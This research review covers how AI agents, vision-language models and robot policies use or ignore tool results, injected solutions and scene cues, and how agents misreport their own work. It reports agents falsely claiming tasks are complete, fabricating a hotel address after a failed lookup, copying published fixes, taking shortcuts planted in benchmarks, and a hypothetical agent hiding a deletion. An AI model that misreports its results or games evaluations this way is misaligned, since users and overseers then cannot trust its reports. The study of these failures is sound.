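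In a later test, CodeV often failed to recognize what it had cropped. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced each model's first crop with either one centered on the target or a random one that lacked it, then read what the model wrote next. DeepEyes reported seeing the target in 98.8% of the crops that lacked it. CodeV made the opposite mistake and reported not seeing the target in 87.9% of the crops that showed it. It also reported not seeing the target in 84.1% of its own relevant crops, so the swap itself doesn't explain the mistake.

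### Separating the crop from the act of cropping

In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked whether crops cause the answers that follow them. They drew a causal graph with three routes to the answer. In the first, the model answers directly from the full image and the question. In the second, it requests a crop and uses what the crop shows. In the third, the request alone affects the answer, regardless of what the crop shows.

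In an example of the last route, DeepEyes guessed that a glove was rubber and zoomed in "to confirm its material". The researchers returned random noise instead of the crop, and the model wrote that the glove was "indeed made of a flexible material" and answered rubber.

To tell these routes apart, the researchers intervened at three levels. At the level of the policy, they turned cropping off. At the level of the whole run, or trajectory, they replaced every crop with a random one of the same shape from the same photograph. At the level of a single step, they replaced one crop and left everything before it unchanged. The first two interventions gave these accuracies on V\*:

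| Model | No cropping | Real crops | Random crops | Calls per question, real and random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 and 9.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 and 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 and 6.5 |

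DeepEyes cropped the image about once per question, and its accuracy was the same whether the crop was real, random or absent. Thyme's accuracy also changed little, but this is weaker evidence that crops don't affect the answer, because Thyme hardly ever cropped.

Mini-o3 started from the same base model as DeepEyes, but its accuracy fell sharply with random crops. This is partly a good sign, because the model often detected that the crop didn't show what it had requested and tried again. Random crops showed the target only by luck, so 84.8% of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls, and a run that ended without an answer counted as wrong.

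To find out how much of the collapse came from running out of calls, the researchers repeated the test and made each model answer when it reached the limit. Mini-o3's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 36.6%, recovering only 13 of the 64 lost points. Qwen3-VL-8B recovered 43 of 61 points.

Wang and colleagues take the remaining loss as evidence that the crops had supplied useful information. But Mini-o3 scored 82.3% with no crops at all, so losing that information should lower its score by about 5 points rather than 51. Most of its remaining loss must come from how it reacts to a long series of irrelevant pictures. It still had the original photograph, but it could no longer answer questions that it normally gets right from that photograph alone.

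Qwen3-VL-8B scored higher with black rectangles (61.8%) than with random crops. In one run, it treated the black rectangle as a technical problem and went back to the full image. A random crop shows the wrong place but looks ordinary, so it gives a model less reason to go back.

### How much a single crop contributes

Replacing every crop also changes the model's later calls. To isolate one crop, Wang and colleagues stop the run and read the probabilities that the model gives to the answer options. They define the probability gap *g* as the probability of the correct option minus that of the strongest wrong one. Visual Evidence Gain (VEG) compares how the gap changes after the real crop and after a random one:

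VEG = ( *g*_real − *g*_before ) − ( *g*_random − *g*_before )

Suppose that before cropping, the model gives "rubber" a probability of 0.50 and "leather" 0.30, a gap of 0.20. After the real crop, the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, a gap of 0.75. After a random crop, they are 0.60 and 0.25, a gap of 0.35. The real crop raised the gap by 0.55 and the random crop by 0.15, so the VEG is 0.40. Because the starting gap cancels out, VEG equals the gap after the real crop minus the gap after the random one.

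For DeepEyes, the average call raised the gap by 0.412 with the real crop and by 0.359 with a random one, so about 87% of the apparent benefit did not depend on what the crop showed. Wang and colleagues attribute that share to the call itself. Part of it may also come from the measurement, since the first reading requires an answer when the model was about to crop.

Real crops, by contrast, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's gap by 0.200 on average, while random ones raised it by 0.001. On 64% of its calls, the gap was already above 0.95 before the crop arrived, leaving almost no room for improvement. On the rest, the average VEG was 0.55. Mini-o3's average VEG was only 0.063, and its later calls contributed less than its early ones.

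### Calling without looking, looking without planning

The researchers use these measurements to sort runs into three groups. *Calling without looking* covers runs in which the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or in which no crop had a VEG of at least 0.01. *Looking without planning* covers runs in which at least one crop helped, but the model either kept cropping after the gap had passed 0.95 or used up its calls. Runs that avoided both problems count as calibrated.

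| Model | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have similar shares of runs labeled "calling without looking", but for different reasons. DeepEyes gained little from its crops even when it was unsure. Qwen3-VL-8B mostly cropped when it already favored the right answer, which wastes computation but is otherwise harmless. A careful agent should sometimes take a second look to confirm a correct belief, so the label is too harsh for many of these runs.

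Calibrated runs supplied most of the accuracy that cropping added, including 3.3 of Mini-o3's 5.5 points. This is partly expected, because VEG measures movement toward the correct answer, so the sorting rule tends to label runs as calibrated when cropping helped. The difference between models is stronger evidence, since DeepEyes had few calibrated runs and gained nothing overall.

The audit covers only six open models, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and one tool, cropping. Wang and colleagues suspect that rewarding only the final answer during training causes both problems, but they did not test this.

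### Solutions that agents see and leave unused

A model that ignores a crop may still have read the answer from the full image. An agent working in text has no second view like this, so an experimenter can put a useful fact in one place and check whether the agent uses it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) did this with a complete solution to the task, a method they call *solution injection*.

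For Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the researchers put a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. For AppWorld, where agents manage emails, notes and calendars in simulated apps, the researchers added a command whose help text says that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's transcript and whether the agent then used it, counting even opening the file as use.

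| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79% to 81% | 37% to 50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53% to 98% | 6% to 17% |
| AppWorld | 91% to 100% | 0.3% to 6.3% |

The ranges cover three models: OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a fine-tuned version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning. In one AppWorld run, gpt-oss-120b listed "solution" among the available apps, between a note-taking app and Splitwise, then went straight to the phone app. Having a complete solution available raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

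Several settings changed how often agents used what they saw:

- **Tools.** Giving gpt-oss-120b a file editor as well as a command line lowered its use of the solution on SWE-Bench from 17.4% to 11.3% of runs in one agent program and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another.
- **Reasoning.** Raising the same model's reasoning budget from low to high raised use on Terminal-Bench from 11% to 37%. On AppWorld, use stayed below 1% at every level.
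- **Instructions.** Telling the agent to explore and to investigate every file it found raised use on Terminal-Bench from 23% to 37%.

Engländer and colleagues argue that the settings that make agents most responsive to discoveries also give the best results on the original benchmarks. Their data support this for instructions but not for tools, since agents with the file editor succeeded more often but used the solution less. An agent with a good tool for its usual method may have less need to look around.

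Narrow training had a similar trade-off. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of command-line tasks. With the solution available on AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy succeeded more often on a single attempt (44.2% against 34.5%) but used the solution less often (3.7% against 6.3%). Over ten attempts, it used the solution at least once on 26.9% of tasks, compared with 41.5% for the other copy. On SWE-Bench, however, the copy trained on the test domain, software bugs, used the solution more often than the one trained on command-line tasks.

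### Whether the agents were avoiding cheating

A file called "solution.sh" looks like an answer key, so a well-behaved agent might leave it alone on purpose. If so, these low rates would be a sign of honesty.

Engländer and colleagues checked whether agents were avoiding the solution deliberately. They had GLM-4.7 classify the reasoning that followed each discovery in gpt-oss-120b and GLM-4.7 runs that never used the solution. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 4.9% of these runs. The share of runs in which the reasoning never mentioned the solution ranged from 50% for gpt-oss-120b on Terminal-Bench to 99.6% for GLM-4.7 on AppWorld. However, the classifier had no category for avoiding the solution because using it would be cheating, and an agent can avoid something without writing down why.

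Other results in the study are stronger evidence against the cheating explanation. When the researchers put the solution in a file called "README.md", which programmers routinely read first, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as when the file was called "solution.sh". When they interrupted the agent after it found the solution to ask whether anything it had observed might be relevant, use of the solution rose from 37% to 53%. They did not mention the solution or give permission to use it, although an agent could have taken the question as a hint.

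Coding agents do not generally avoid available answers either. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model tested tried to recover the answer to hard problems instead of working it out. Cursor, which makes coding software, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model had looked up the published fix online and copied it in 57% of them. Evaluators at NIST, the US standards agency, found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in a configuration file. In *BAITBENCH* (Prasad et al., 2026), leading agents took optional shortcuts planted in machine learning tasks in 57.1% of runs.

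These findings are consistent with agents ignoring injected solutions if agents mainly act on information they were looking for. An agent with a plan would then ignore a solution it didn't ask for, even though it would use one it had searched for when stuck. But the studies tested different models, so some of the difference may come from their training. Solution injection would be a poor test of attention for a model that has learned not to use answer keys.

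Agents also leave information unused when using it would not be cheating. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested agents that could retrieve notes from earlier work. In 55 difficult episodes, the retrieved notes contained the correct value, but the agents acted on it in only 30 of them.

Zhang, Chundur and colleagues gave agents a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions about its results (*Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, 2026). When the simulator's report arrived as a file with a table of contents, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. They usually read another file instead, which they had told the simulator to write and which gave the same result with more digits. In one run, GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in that file and chose 2.750, but the correct option was 2.751, the value in the unopened report.

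With the simulation held fixed, delivering the report this way lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 points. Telling it to round correctly didn't help, but telling it to answer from the report did. It then answered correctly about 99% of the time when it had seen the correct value. These agents were using the tool's output, but they were reading it from the copy that was easier to misread.

### Believing a tool that is wrong

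Agents would not do better by following every tool result. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search, a second language model that summarized documents, and a program that ran code. They altered the part of each result that mattered. For example, search results named the former German chancellor Olaf Scholz as the current one, and the code tool returned numbers that were off by 1% to 100%, half of them with the wrong sign.

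The *adoption rate* is how often an agent's final answer contains false information when a tool has returned it. The *override rate* is the same figure, but only for questions the model answers correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Running code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Four leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, adopted false search results about half the time, with override rates of 33% to 40%. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) reports a similar pattern when the tool is a neural network that makes predictions about linked data. Agents deferred to its predictions, and stronger models deferred more.

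Some of this trust is reasonable. The models solved about 85% of the arithmetic problems without the code tool. If a normal code tool is right 99.9% of the time, then over 10,000 problems the tool would be right and the model wrong about 1,500 times, and the reverse would happen about 9 times. An agent that accepts the tool's answer when the two disagree will nearly always be right, except in an experiment that makes every tool result wrong. Search results deserve similar trust on events too recent to be in a model's training data.

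But the agents also accepted results they should have questioned. When the search results gave an answer unrelated to the question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, the agents adopted it 12.6% of the time. Even for facts that never change, such as which animal first orbited the Earth, search results overrode the agents' own answers more than half the time.

Agents often noticed a conflict with a tool's result but reported the result anyway. When two Qwen models that show their full reasoning adopted a false result from the code tool, they mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of runs and wrote down the correct value in 64% to 73%. Across all models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false search or code results warned the user.

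### Trust that tracks reliability

Ignoring good tool results and believing bad ones call for opposite corrections. Training an agent to change its answer whenever a tool returns something would raise its score on solution injection but also make it easier to mislead. It would be better to train the agent to weigh each result by its reliability, as Bayes' rule requires for a notice on a screen.

Yang and colleagues came close to measuring this directly by attaching reliability labels to false search results and telling six models to take the labels into account. The models adopted 74.9% of the results labeled "High" and 70.3% of those labeled "Low". When the labels were numbers, the models adopted 73.7% of results with a stated reliability of 0.95 and 71.5% of those with 0.10. The labels barely changed how often the models adopted a result, even though one that is wrong nine times out of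 ten should count for very little.

Telling the same models to compare tool results with what they already knew lowered adoption of false search results from 75.4% to 67.6%, but it also lowered accuracy with correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%. Telling them to check conflicting results with further tool calls preserved that accuracy but lowered adoption only to 70.0%. This second instruction worked better with the code tool, where adoption fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. An agent can test a code tool with a sum whose answer it knows, but a second search may return the same false claim.

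## Robot policies that repeat learned movements

An agent that uses tools usually writes something after each result, so researchers can check whether it noticed a conflict. Many robot models, however, output only movements, so researchers test what these models rely on by changing the scene or the instruction and watching where the arm goes.

### How a robot can score well from memory

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM that developers have trained further to control a robot, mostly by having it imitate recorded demonstrations. It takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs a short series of movements. The robot carries out some of them, and then the model receives new images.

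Researchers commonly test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with four main suites of ten tasks each. In the Object suite, the arm puts various groceries in a basket, and in the Spatial suite, it picks up a bowl from various places. The Goal suite has ten different tasks in one scene, and the Long suite has tasks with several steps. The best models succeed about 97% of the time.

These scores are less impressive than they look. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for almost invisible shifts in the objects' starting positions. A model that remembers where the soup was can therefore pick it up without finding it in the image.

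Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the difference with two idealized policies:

Grounded: *a* ~ π( · | *g*(*s*, *r*(ℓ)) )

Lookup: *a* ~ π( · | *k*(ℓ) )

Here *a* is the movement, *s* the scene and ℓ the instruction. The grounded policy works out which object the instruction refers to, *r*(ℓ), and *g* locates it in the scene. The lookup policy finds the most similar instruction from training, *k*(ℓ), and repeats the movement that went with it. If the soup is always in the same place in the demonstrations, both policies produce the same movement and fit the demonstrations equally well.

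### What happens when the scene changes

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the background or the instruction. Some of the new instructions only rephrase the old ones, while others ask for a different task using familiar objects and actions. This table averages the success rates for the four suites on LIBERO-PRO's results page:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
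| None | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| Object appearance | 93% | 91% | 96% |
| Rephrased instruction | 97% | 91% | 96% |
| Background | 68% | 39% | 53% |
| Object positions | 0% | under 1% | 21% |
| Different task | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The models did well only when the old movement still worked. Even π0.5's 21% success rate was very uneven across tasks. In the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded at least 88% of the time on four of the rearranged tasks and never on the other six.

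In one test, Zhou and colleagues replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and the arm picked up the soup as if it were the dressing. In another, they replaced the instruction with "xxx", and the arm still put the dressing in the basket. They conclude that high LIBERO scores largely reflect rote memorization.

The near-zero scores on different tasks are probably too low. Zhang, Li and colleagues later measured 29.6% for π0.5 and 24.7% for π0 across three of the suites in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026). Chen and colleagues also had to correct how the benchmark delivers its instructions, so the benchmark may have caused some of the original failures. But even the later figures are far below the standard scores.

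A robot policy that has memorized a movement can still use vision to adjust it. When Chen and colleagues moved a target by 10 cm, π0.5 generally followed it. They then swapped the target with another object and shifted both. In all nine of these tests, the arm tracked the wrong object, which was now near the target's usual place. π0.5 relied on memory to choose where to go and used vision to guide the arm once it got close.

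### Whether the scene or the instruction sets the destination

Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed in five tasks from the Object suite. When they swapped the positions of the requested object and another, five of the six models went to the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 attempts. The sixth, π0.5, went there in 121 of 200 attempts and closed the gripper on the requested object in 42.

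This test can't show whether the scene or the instruction triggered the memory, because both were paired with the same place during training. The researchers therefore kept the scene unchanged and asked for a different object, which had stood somewhere else during training.

| Model | Went to the scene's usual target | Went to the requested object's old place | Reached the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
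| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

The first three models mostly did what they had learned to do in that scene, which the researchers call a *scene shortcut*. The other three responded to the new instruction but went to where the object had been in training, which is an *instruction shortcut*. A success rate alone would not distinguish these two errors.

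### Testing whether the model had found the object

A model that goes to the soup's old place may have failed to find the soup, or may have found it and gone to the old place anyway. To tell these apart, Zhang and colleagues first measured the attention from the words naming an object to each part of the image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of this attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. Across nine objects, the moved object received 6.4 times the image's average attention, but only 1.3 times when the instruction named something else. In π0, attention from the object's name did not follow the object to its new position.

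Attention is weak evidence about what drives an action, so the researchers also intervened. In π0.5, the instruction can affect movement in two ways. The image tokens can read the instruction and pass on where the named object is, or the part of the model that produces movements can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each connection in turn, without changing the image or the instruction:

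| Connection blocked | Reached the moved object, of 200 | Completed the task, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 15 |
| Instruction to image | 0 | 5 |
| Instruction to movement | 64 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 8 |

The middle column leaves out two of the five tasks because, in those two, the object was moved to another learned location, so the arm could have reached it from memory. The column can therefore show fewer reaches than completed tasks.

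Blocking the direct connection more than doubled the number of reaches, although it gave the model no new information. In those additional cases, π0.5 must have been able to locate the object, but the remembered place had overridden the visual input, which is a fusion failure. The arm still failed to complete the task in 119 of 200 attempts, so the shortcut doesn't explain every failure.

In another test of what the direct connection carries, the arm was supposed to fetch orange juice, but the researchers sent a different object's instruction through this connection only. The gripper closed at that object's old place in 16 of 50 attempts. It never did so when the connection carried the correct instruction or nothing.

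With everything in its usual place, π0.5 reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts without the direct connection. The model barely needed the connection for the tasks it had learned, but there was no sign in those tasks that the connection could cause harm.

### Strengthening what the model sees

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), requires no retraining. π0.5 plans a movement by starting with random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. At each step, PSG measures how much each connection contributes to the adjustment *v*:

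*v*_g = *v* − *v*(object names hidden from the image tokens)

*v*_d = *v* − *v*(instruction hidden from the movement tokens)

*v*_new = *v* + 5*v*_g − *v*_d

The method amplifies the effect of locating the object, *v*_g, and removes the direct effect of the instruction, *v*_d. It doesn't require the object's location as input.

An earlier method treats the instruction as a whole. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, compare the movements a model plans with and without the instruction, then amplify the difference. They call this Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG). Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on π0.5:

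| Test | π0.5 | With CAG | With PSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved objects, Object suite | 16.6% | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Moved objects, three suites | 31.7% | 29.6% | 44.7% |
| Different tasks, three suites | 29.6% | 32.1% | 34.3% |
| Original tasks, four suites | 96.7% | 87.7% | 95.2% |

Amplifying the whole instruction can also amplify the memory of an object's old place. With CAG, the arm reached the moved alphabet soup in only 5 of 50 attempts, down from 21, and mostly grabbed the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. However, *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models* (Zhan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar contrast with retraining on rephrased instructions, and its method slightly outperformed PSG on moved objects, with 46.1% success.

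The 40.8% figure somewhat overstates PSG's performance, because the researchers chose its settings using some of the same tasks and starting positions. On attempts where both the task and the starting position were different, success rose from 13.9% to 28.2%. PSG amplifies what the model sees, so it can't help if the model hasn't found the object. It didn't help with the barbecue sauce, whose name barely directed the model's attention to the right bottle. When targets were more than 30 cm from their usual place, the robot reached them in 50% of attempts with PSG, up from 24%, but success rose only from 6% to 13%.

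### When the training data makes an input redundant

The scene shortcut is the opposite problem, because the arm acts on a familiar view and ignores what the user asked for. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, tested how far the scene alone could take a model by training and testing one without any instructions:

| LIBERO suite | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
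| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene goes with one task, so the model can identify the task from the scene alone. In the Goal suite, ten tasks share one scene. A policy that always performed the same task would succeed about 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what the model scored.

This shows that the instructions were unnecessary in three suites, but not that models trained with instructions ignore them. Fang and colleagues tested that by running released models without instructions. The average success rate was 69.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 51.7% for π0.5 and 18.5% for π0. These results match the tests by Zhang and colleagues, in which OpenVLA-OFT followed the scene and π0 followed the instruction.

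Lian and colleagues explain the scene shortcut with an inequality from information theory:

*I*(ℓ; *a* | *v*) ≤ *H*(ℓ | *v*)

The left side is how much the instruction ℓ reduces uncertainty about the movement *a* once the image *v* is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too. In that case, using the instruction can't improve the model's predictions on the training data.

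Conversely, if the soup is always in the same place in the training data, the instruction alone determines where the arm should go, and the image adds almost nothing. In both cases, the policy can learn to ignore the redundant input.

In the Object suite, the two inputs are nearly redundant because either one is enough to identify the usual movement. The data therefore doesn't determine which one a model will neglect, and different models trained on LIBERO developed different shortcuts. Earlier training probably matters too, since π0.5 already directed attention from an object's name to its current position before its LIBERO training, while π0 did not.

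If redundancy is the cause, more demonstrations of the same kind shouldn't help much. When Chen and colleagues varied the amount of LIBERO data from 25% to 100% of the original, success with swapped objects or different tasks always stayed at least 34 points below the standard score. They then added demonstrations in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes, and trained on matching examples together. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%.

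Scenes that require different movements must also look different in the new demonstrations. In one early attempt, mirrored scenes required different movements but looked too similar, and success on the original Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

LangForce instead changes the training objective. It rewards the model when its planned movement makes the instruction easier to infer than the image alone does:

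log *p*(ℓ | *a*, *v*) − log *p*(ℓ | *v*)

On four simulated tasks from another benchmark, this raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%.

Neither approach guarantees that a robot will learn to follow instructions in general. In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) gave π0.5 new instructions in familiar scenes. Training on one new task raised success on it from 3.75% to 90%, but training on five new tasks and one original task reached only 28% on the new ones. When they mixed the same five with all 40 original tasks, the old shortcut again worked for most of the training data, and success fell to 4%.

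### What the simulations say about physical robots

A model can score above 95% in simulation while relying on a shortcut, but the simulations don't measure how often physical robots fail this way. LIBERO is unusually repetitive, whereas a robot trained in many homes would see the same objects in many places. Zhang and colleagues also tested PSG only in simulation.

Chen and colleagues trained models to control a physical UR5e robot arm, using 400 demonstrations per model. When objects were in new positions, the arm succeeded in 3 of 40 attempts with ordinary training and 35 of 40 with their method. This suggests that repetitive demonstrations can cause the same problem outside simulation. But their method changes both the demonstrations and how the model trains on them, so this comparison can't show how much each change contributed.

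Lian and colleagues also tested LangForce on another robot arm, which had to pick up one of four vegetables. The arm succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts with LangForce, compared with 71 with ordinary training. These totals don't separate choosing the wrong vegetable from dropping the right one. The researchers acknowledge that results on such simple tasks are weak evidence about more delicate work.

Lian and colleagues also trained models on two large collections of demonstrations by physical robots. The model's error in predicting movements was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, a difference of about 60%. The instructions were therefore clearly less redundant in these collections than in most of LIBERO, although Lian and colleagues call the errors comparable and see them as a sign that the shortcut also occurs in varied data.

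A shortcut can be hard to notice on a physical robot because the arm still moves smoothly and may put something in the basket. An agent directing the robot could then falsely report that the task is complete.

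## Safety failures when agents act on unchecked beliefs

Suppose an agent clicks Save, assumes the new version of a report is on the disk, and deletes the old one to tidy the folder. If the save failed, the report no longer exists. The agent then tells its user that everything is in order, and by the time the user opens the folder, it may be too late to recover the deleted file.

The wrong belief did damage by making a permanent deletion look safe, and the agent's false report then kept the user from noticing. The user would have had a way to recover if the agent had moved the old version to the trash or mentioned the failed save.

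*HINTBench* includes other failures of this kind. In one, an agent rescheduling a meeting doesn't check the recipient and sends private notes to the wrong contact. In another, a hotel address lookup times out and returns nothing, but the agent says it found every address and makes one up. Later steps can build on such an error, as they did after the wrong first clicks in MiniWoB++, which makes its source hard to find. On a 100-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80 at telling unsafe runs from safe ones but only 36 at locating the risky steps and naming the type of fault.

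### Claiming success after failing

False success means that an agent reports a task as done when the state of the environment shows otherwise. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. Software compared each final database with the correct one and found 1,730 failures. In 36% of these, the agent's last message claimed success, for example by announcing a refund that was not in the database. In 44%, the agent admitted failure, and in the rest, its message was unclear.

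False claims ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasoned at length before its false claims, but mostly about why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

In AppWorld, the set of simulated personal apps, agents falsely reported success in 75.8% of failures. Agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so the result doesn't depend on interpreting their wording. But the figure covers only 1,879 failures by two agent designs running older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out two designs that always write "success", and 3,120 runs that ended without a status. False claims tended to come from runs in which the agent looked up information but changed nothing. Many of these agents probably had no error message to overlook, because they had never attempted the change.

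These figures are shares of failures, but a user who reads "done" needs to know what share of such claims are false. The tau2-bench agents succeeded in 8,146 runs, and if they reported success in all of them, only about 7% of their success claims were false.

False success made up 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. An agent may be less likely to say it has fixed a phone when the customer can see that it still doesn't work. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one domain works this way and it may differ from the others in other respects.

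Developers often use a second language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on real and false successes from tau2-bench. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.64, meaning it rated a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

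Confident wording swayed three judges, who scored how complete each run was on a scale from 0 to 1. They rated runs with phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. Some difference is reasonable because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure, but a confident claim is much weaker evidence of success if agents make it whether or not they succeed.

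A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges. When it flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13%. However, half of its flags were false alarms, and its AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. It had learned which phrases accompany failure in one domain, so confirming that a refund exists still requires checking the database.

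### What the last camera frames showed

*RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in much newer models. Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robot arms on 30 tasks, such as building a house from a picture. Each episode ended when the agent declared the task complete, gave up or reached a limit, and the agent never saw its score.

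| Measure | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes that ended in a completion claim | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| Completion claims that were false | 26.0% | 21.8% |
| Failed episodes that ended in a completion claim | 82.1% | 70.9% |
| False claims that a fresh judge recognized from the final frames | 70.2% | 80.9% |
| False claims made without another look | 69.7% | 92.1% |

The last two rows cover 23 of the tasks. The judge was a model that had no history of the episode and saw only the final frames the agent had already received. For Codex, the judge was GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the agent. The model could therefore recognize most of its own failures from those frames, so poor visual perception doesn't explain those false claims.

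Unlike the agent, though, the judge had no earlier expectations to overcome and was asked a direct question. An agent that never checks whether the task succeeded may miss a failure it would recognize if asked, which fits the high share of claims made without another look. The result would also be weaker evidence if the judge rejected many successful episodes.

The share of failures that end in a false completion claim can rise even as the number of false claims falls. In one comparison, Claude Code failed 38 of 90 episodes when it issued one action at a time, and it claimed completion in 27 of those failures (71%). When it wrote short programs that could check the cameras partway through, it failed 22 episodes and claimed completion in 19 of them (86%), so users would have received eight fewer false reports.

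Checking individual movements helped little, since a robot can place every block securely and still build the wrong structure. When software reported failed grasps and placements to the agent, 13 of 16 failed episodes still ended in a completion claim, compared with 14 of 16 without the checks.

Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, score the work and the report separately. In their benchmark, VIGIL, an agent sees only first-person images of a simulated house, gets no message about whether its actions worked, and has to finish with a report. Each episode gets two scores:

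*W* = 1 if the house is in the required state, otherwise 0

*B* = 1 if *W* = 1 and the final report is correct, otherwise 0

An agent that turns on the right lamp and then wanders until its steps run out gets *W* = 1 and *B* = 0. InternVL3.5-38B often did this. It reached the required state in 39.9% of episodes, but both reached it and reported it correctly in only 17.4%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 reached the state about as often (40.4%) and did both in 37.1% of episodes.

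GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 more often made the opposite mistake, ending 54.0% and 69.9% of all episodes with a false report of success. Across the ten models analyzed most closely, 65% to 88% of such reports came when the agent had made no progress toward the goal. VIGIL can't show whether the agents misjudged the scene or simply used the report to end the episode.

More feedback made Claude Sonnet 4 less likely to claim success falsely, but not much better at the tasks. Telling it when its path was blocked or an object was out of reach cut its false reports by 23 percentage points and raised its score with the report included by only 0.9 points.

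### Confirmations that are false

Sometimes an agent fails because its latest observation is false. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 519 web tasks on both normal and altered websites. The alterations included slow responses, decoy records and forged success messages, all of which a competent user could detect and work around. Six agents that read the pages as text succeeded 22.9 percentage points less often on the altered sites. People's first-attempt success rate fell by 10.0 points on a subset of the tasks.

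The researchers call it a *belief failure* when an agent declares a run finished although a required change is missing. Belief failures made up 75% of the failures they classified for these six agents on altered sites. Depending on the agent, 54% to 85% of the runs it declared finished had failed.

The label is broad, since it also covers an agent that marks four of five emails as read and stops. The agents also failed about 44% of tasks on the normal sites, so the alterations don't account for all of these failures.

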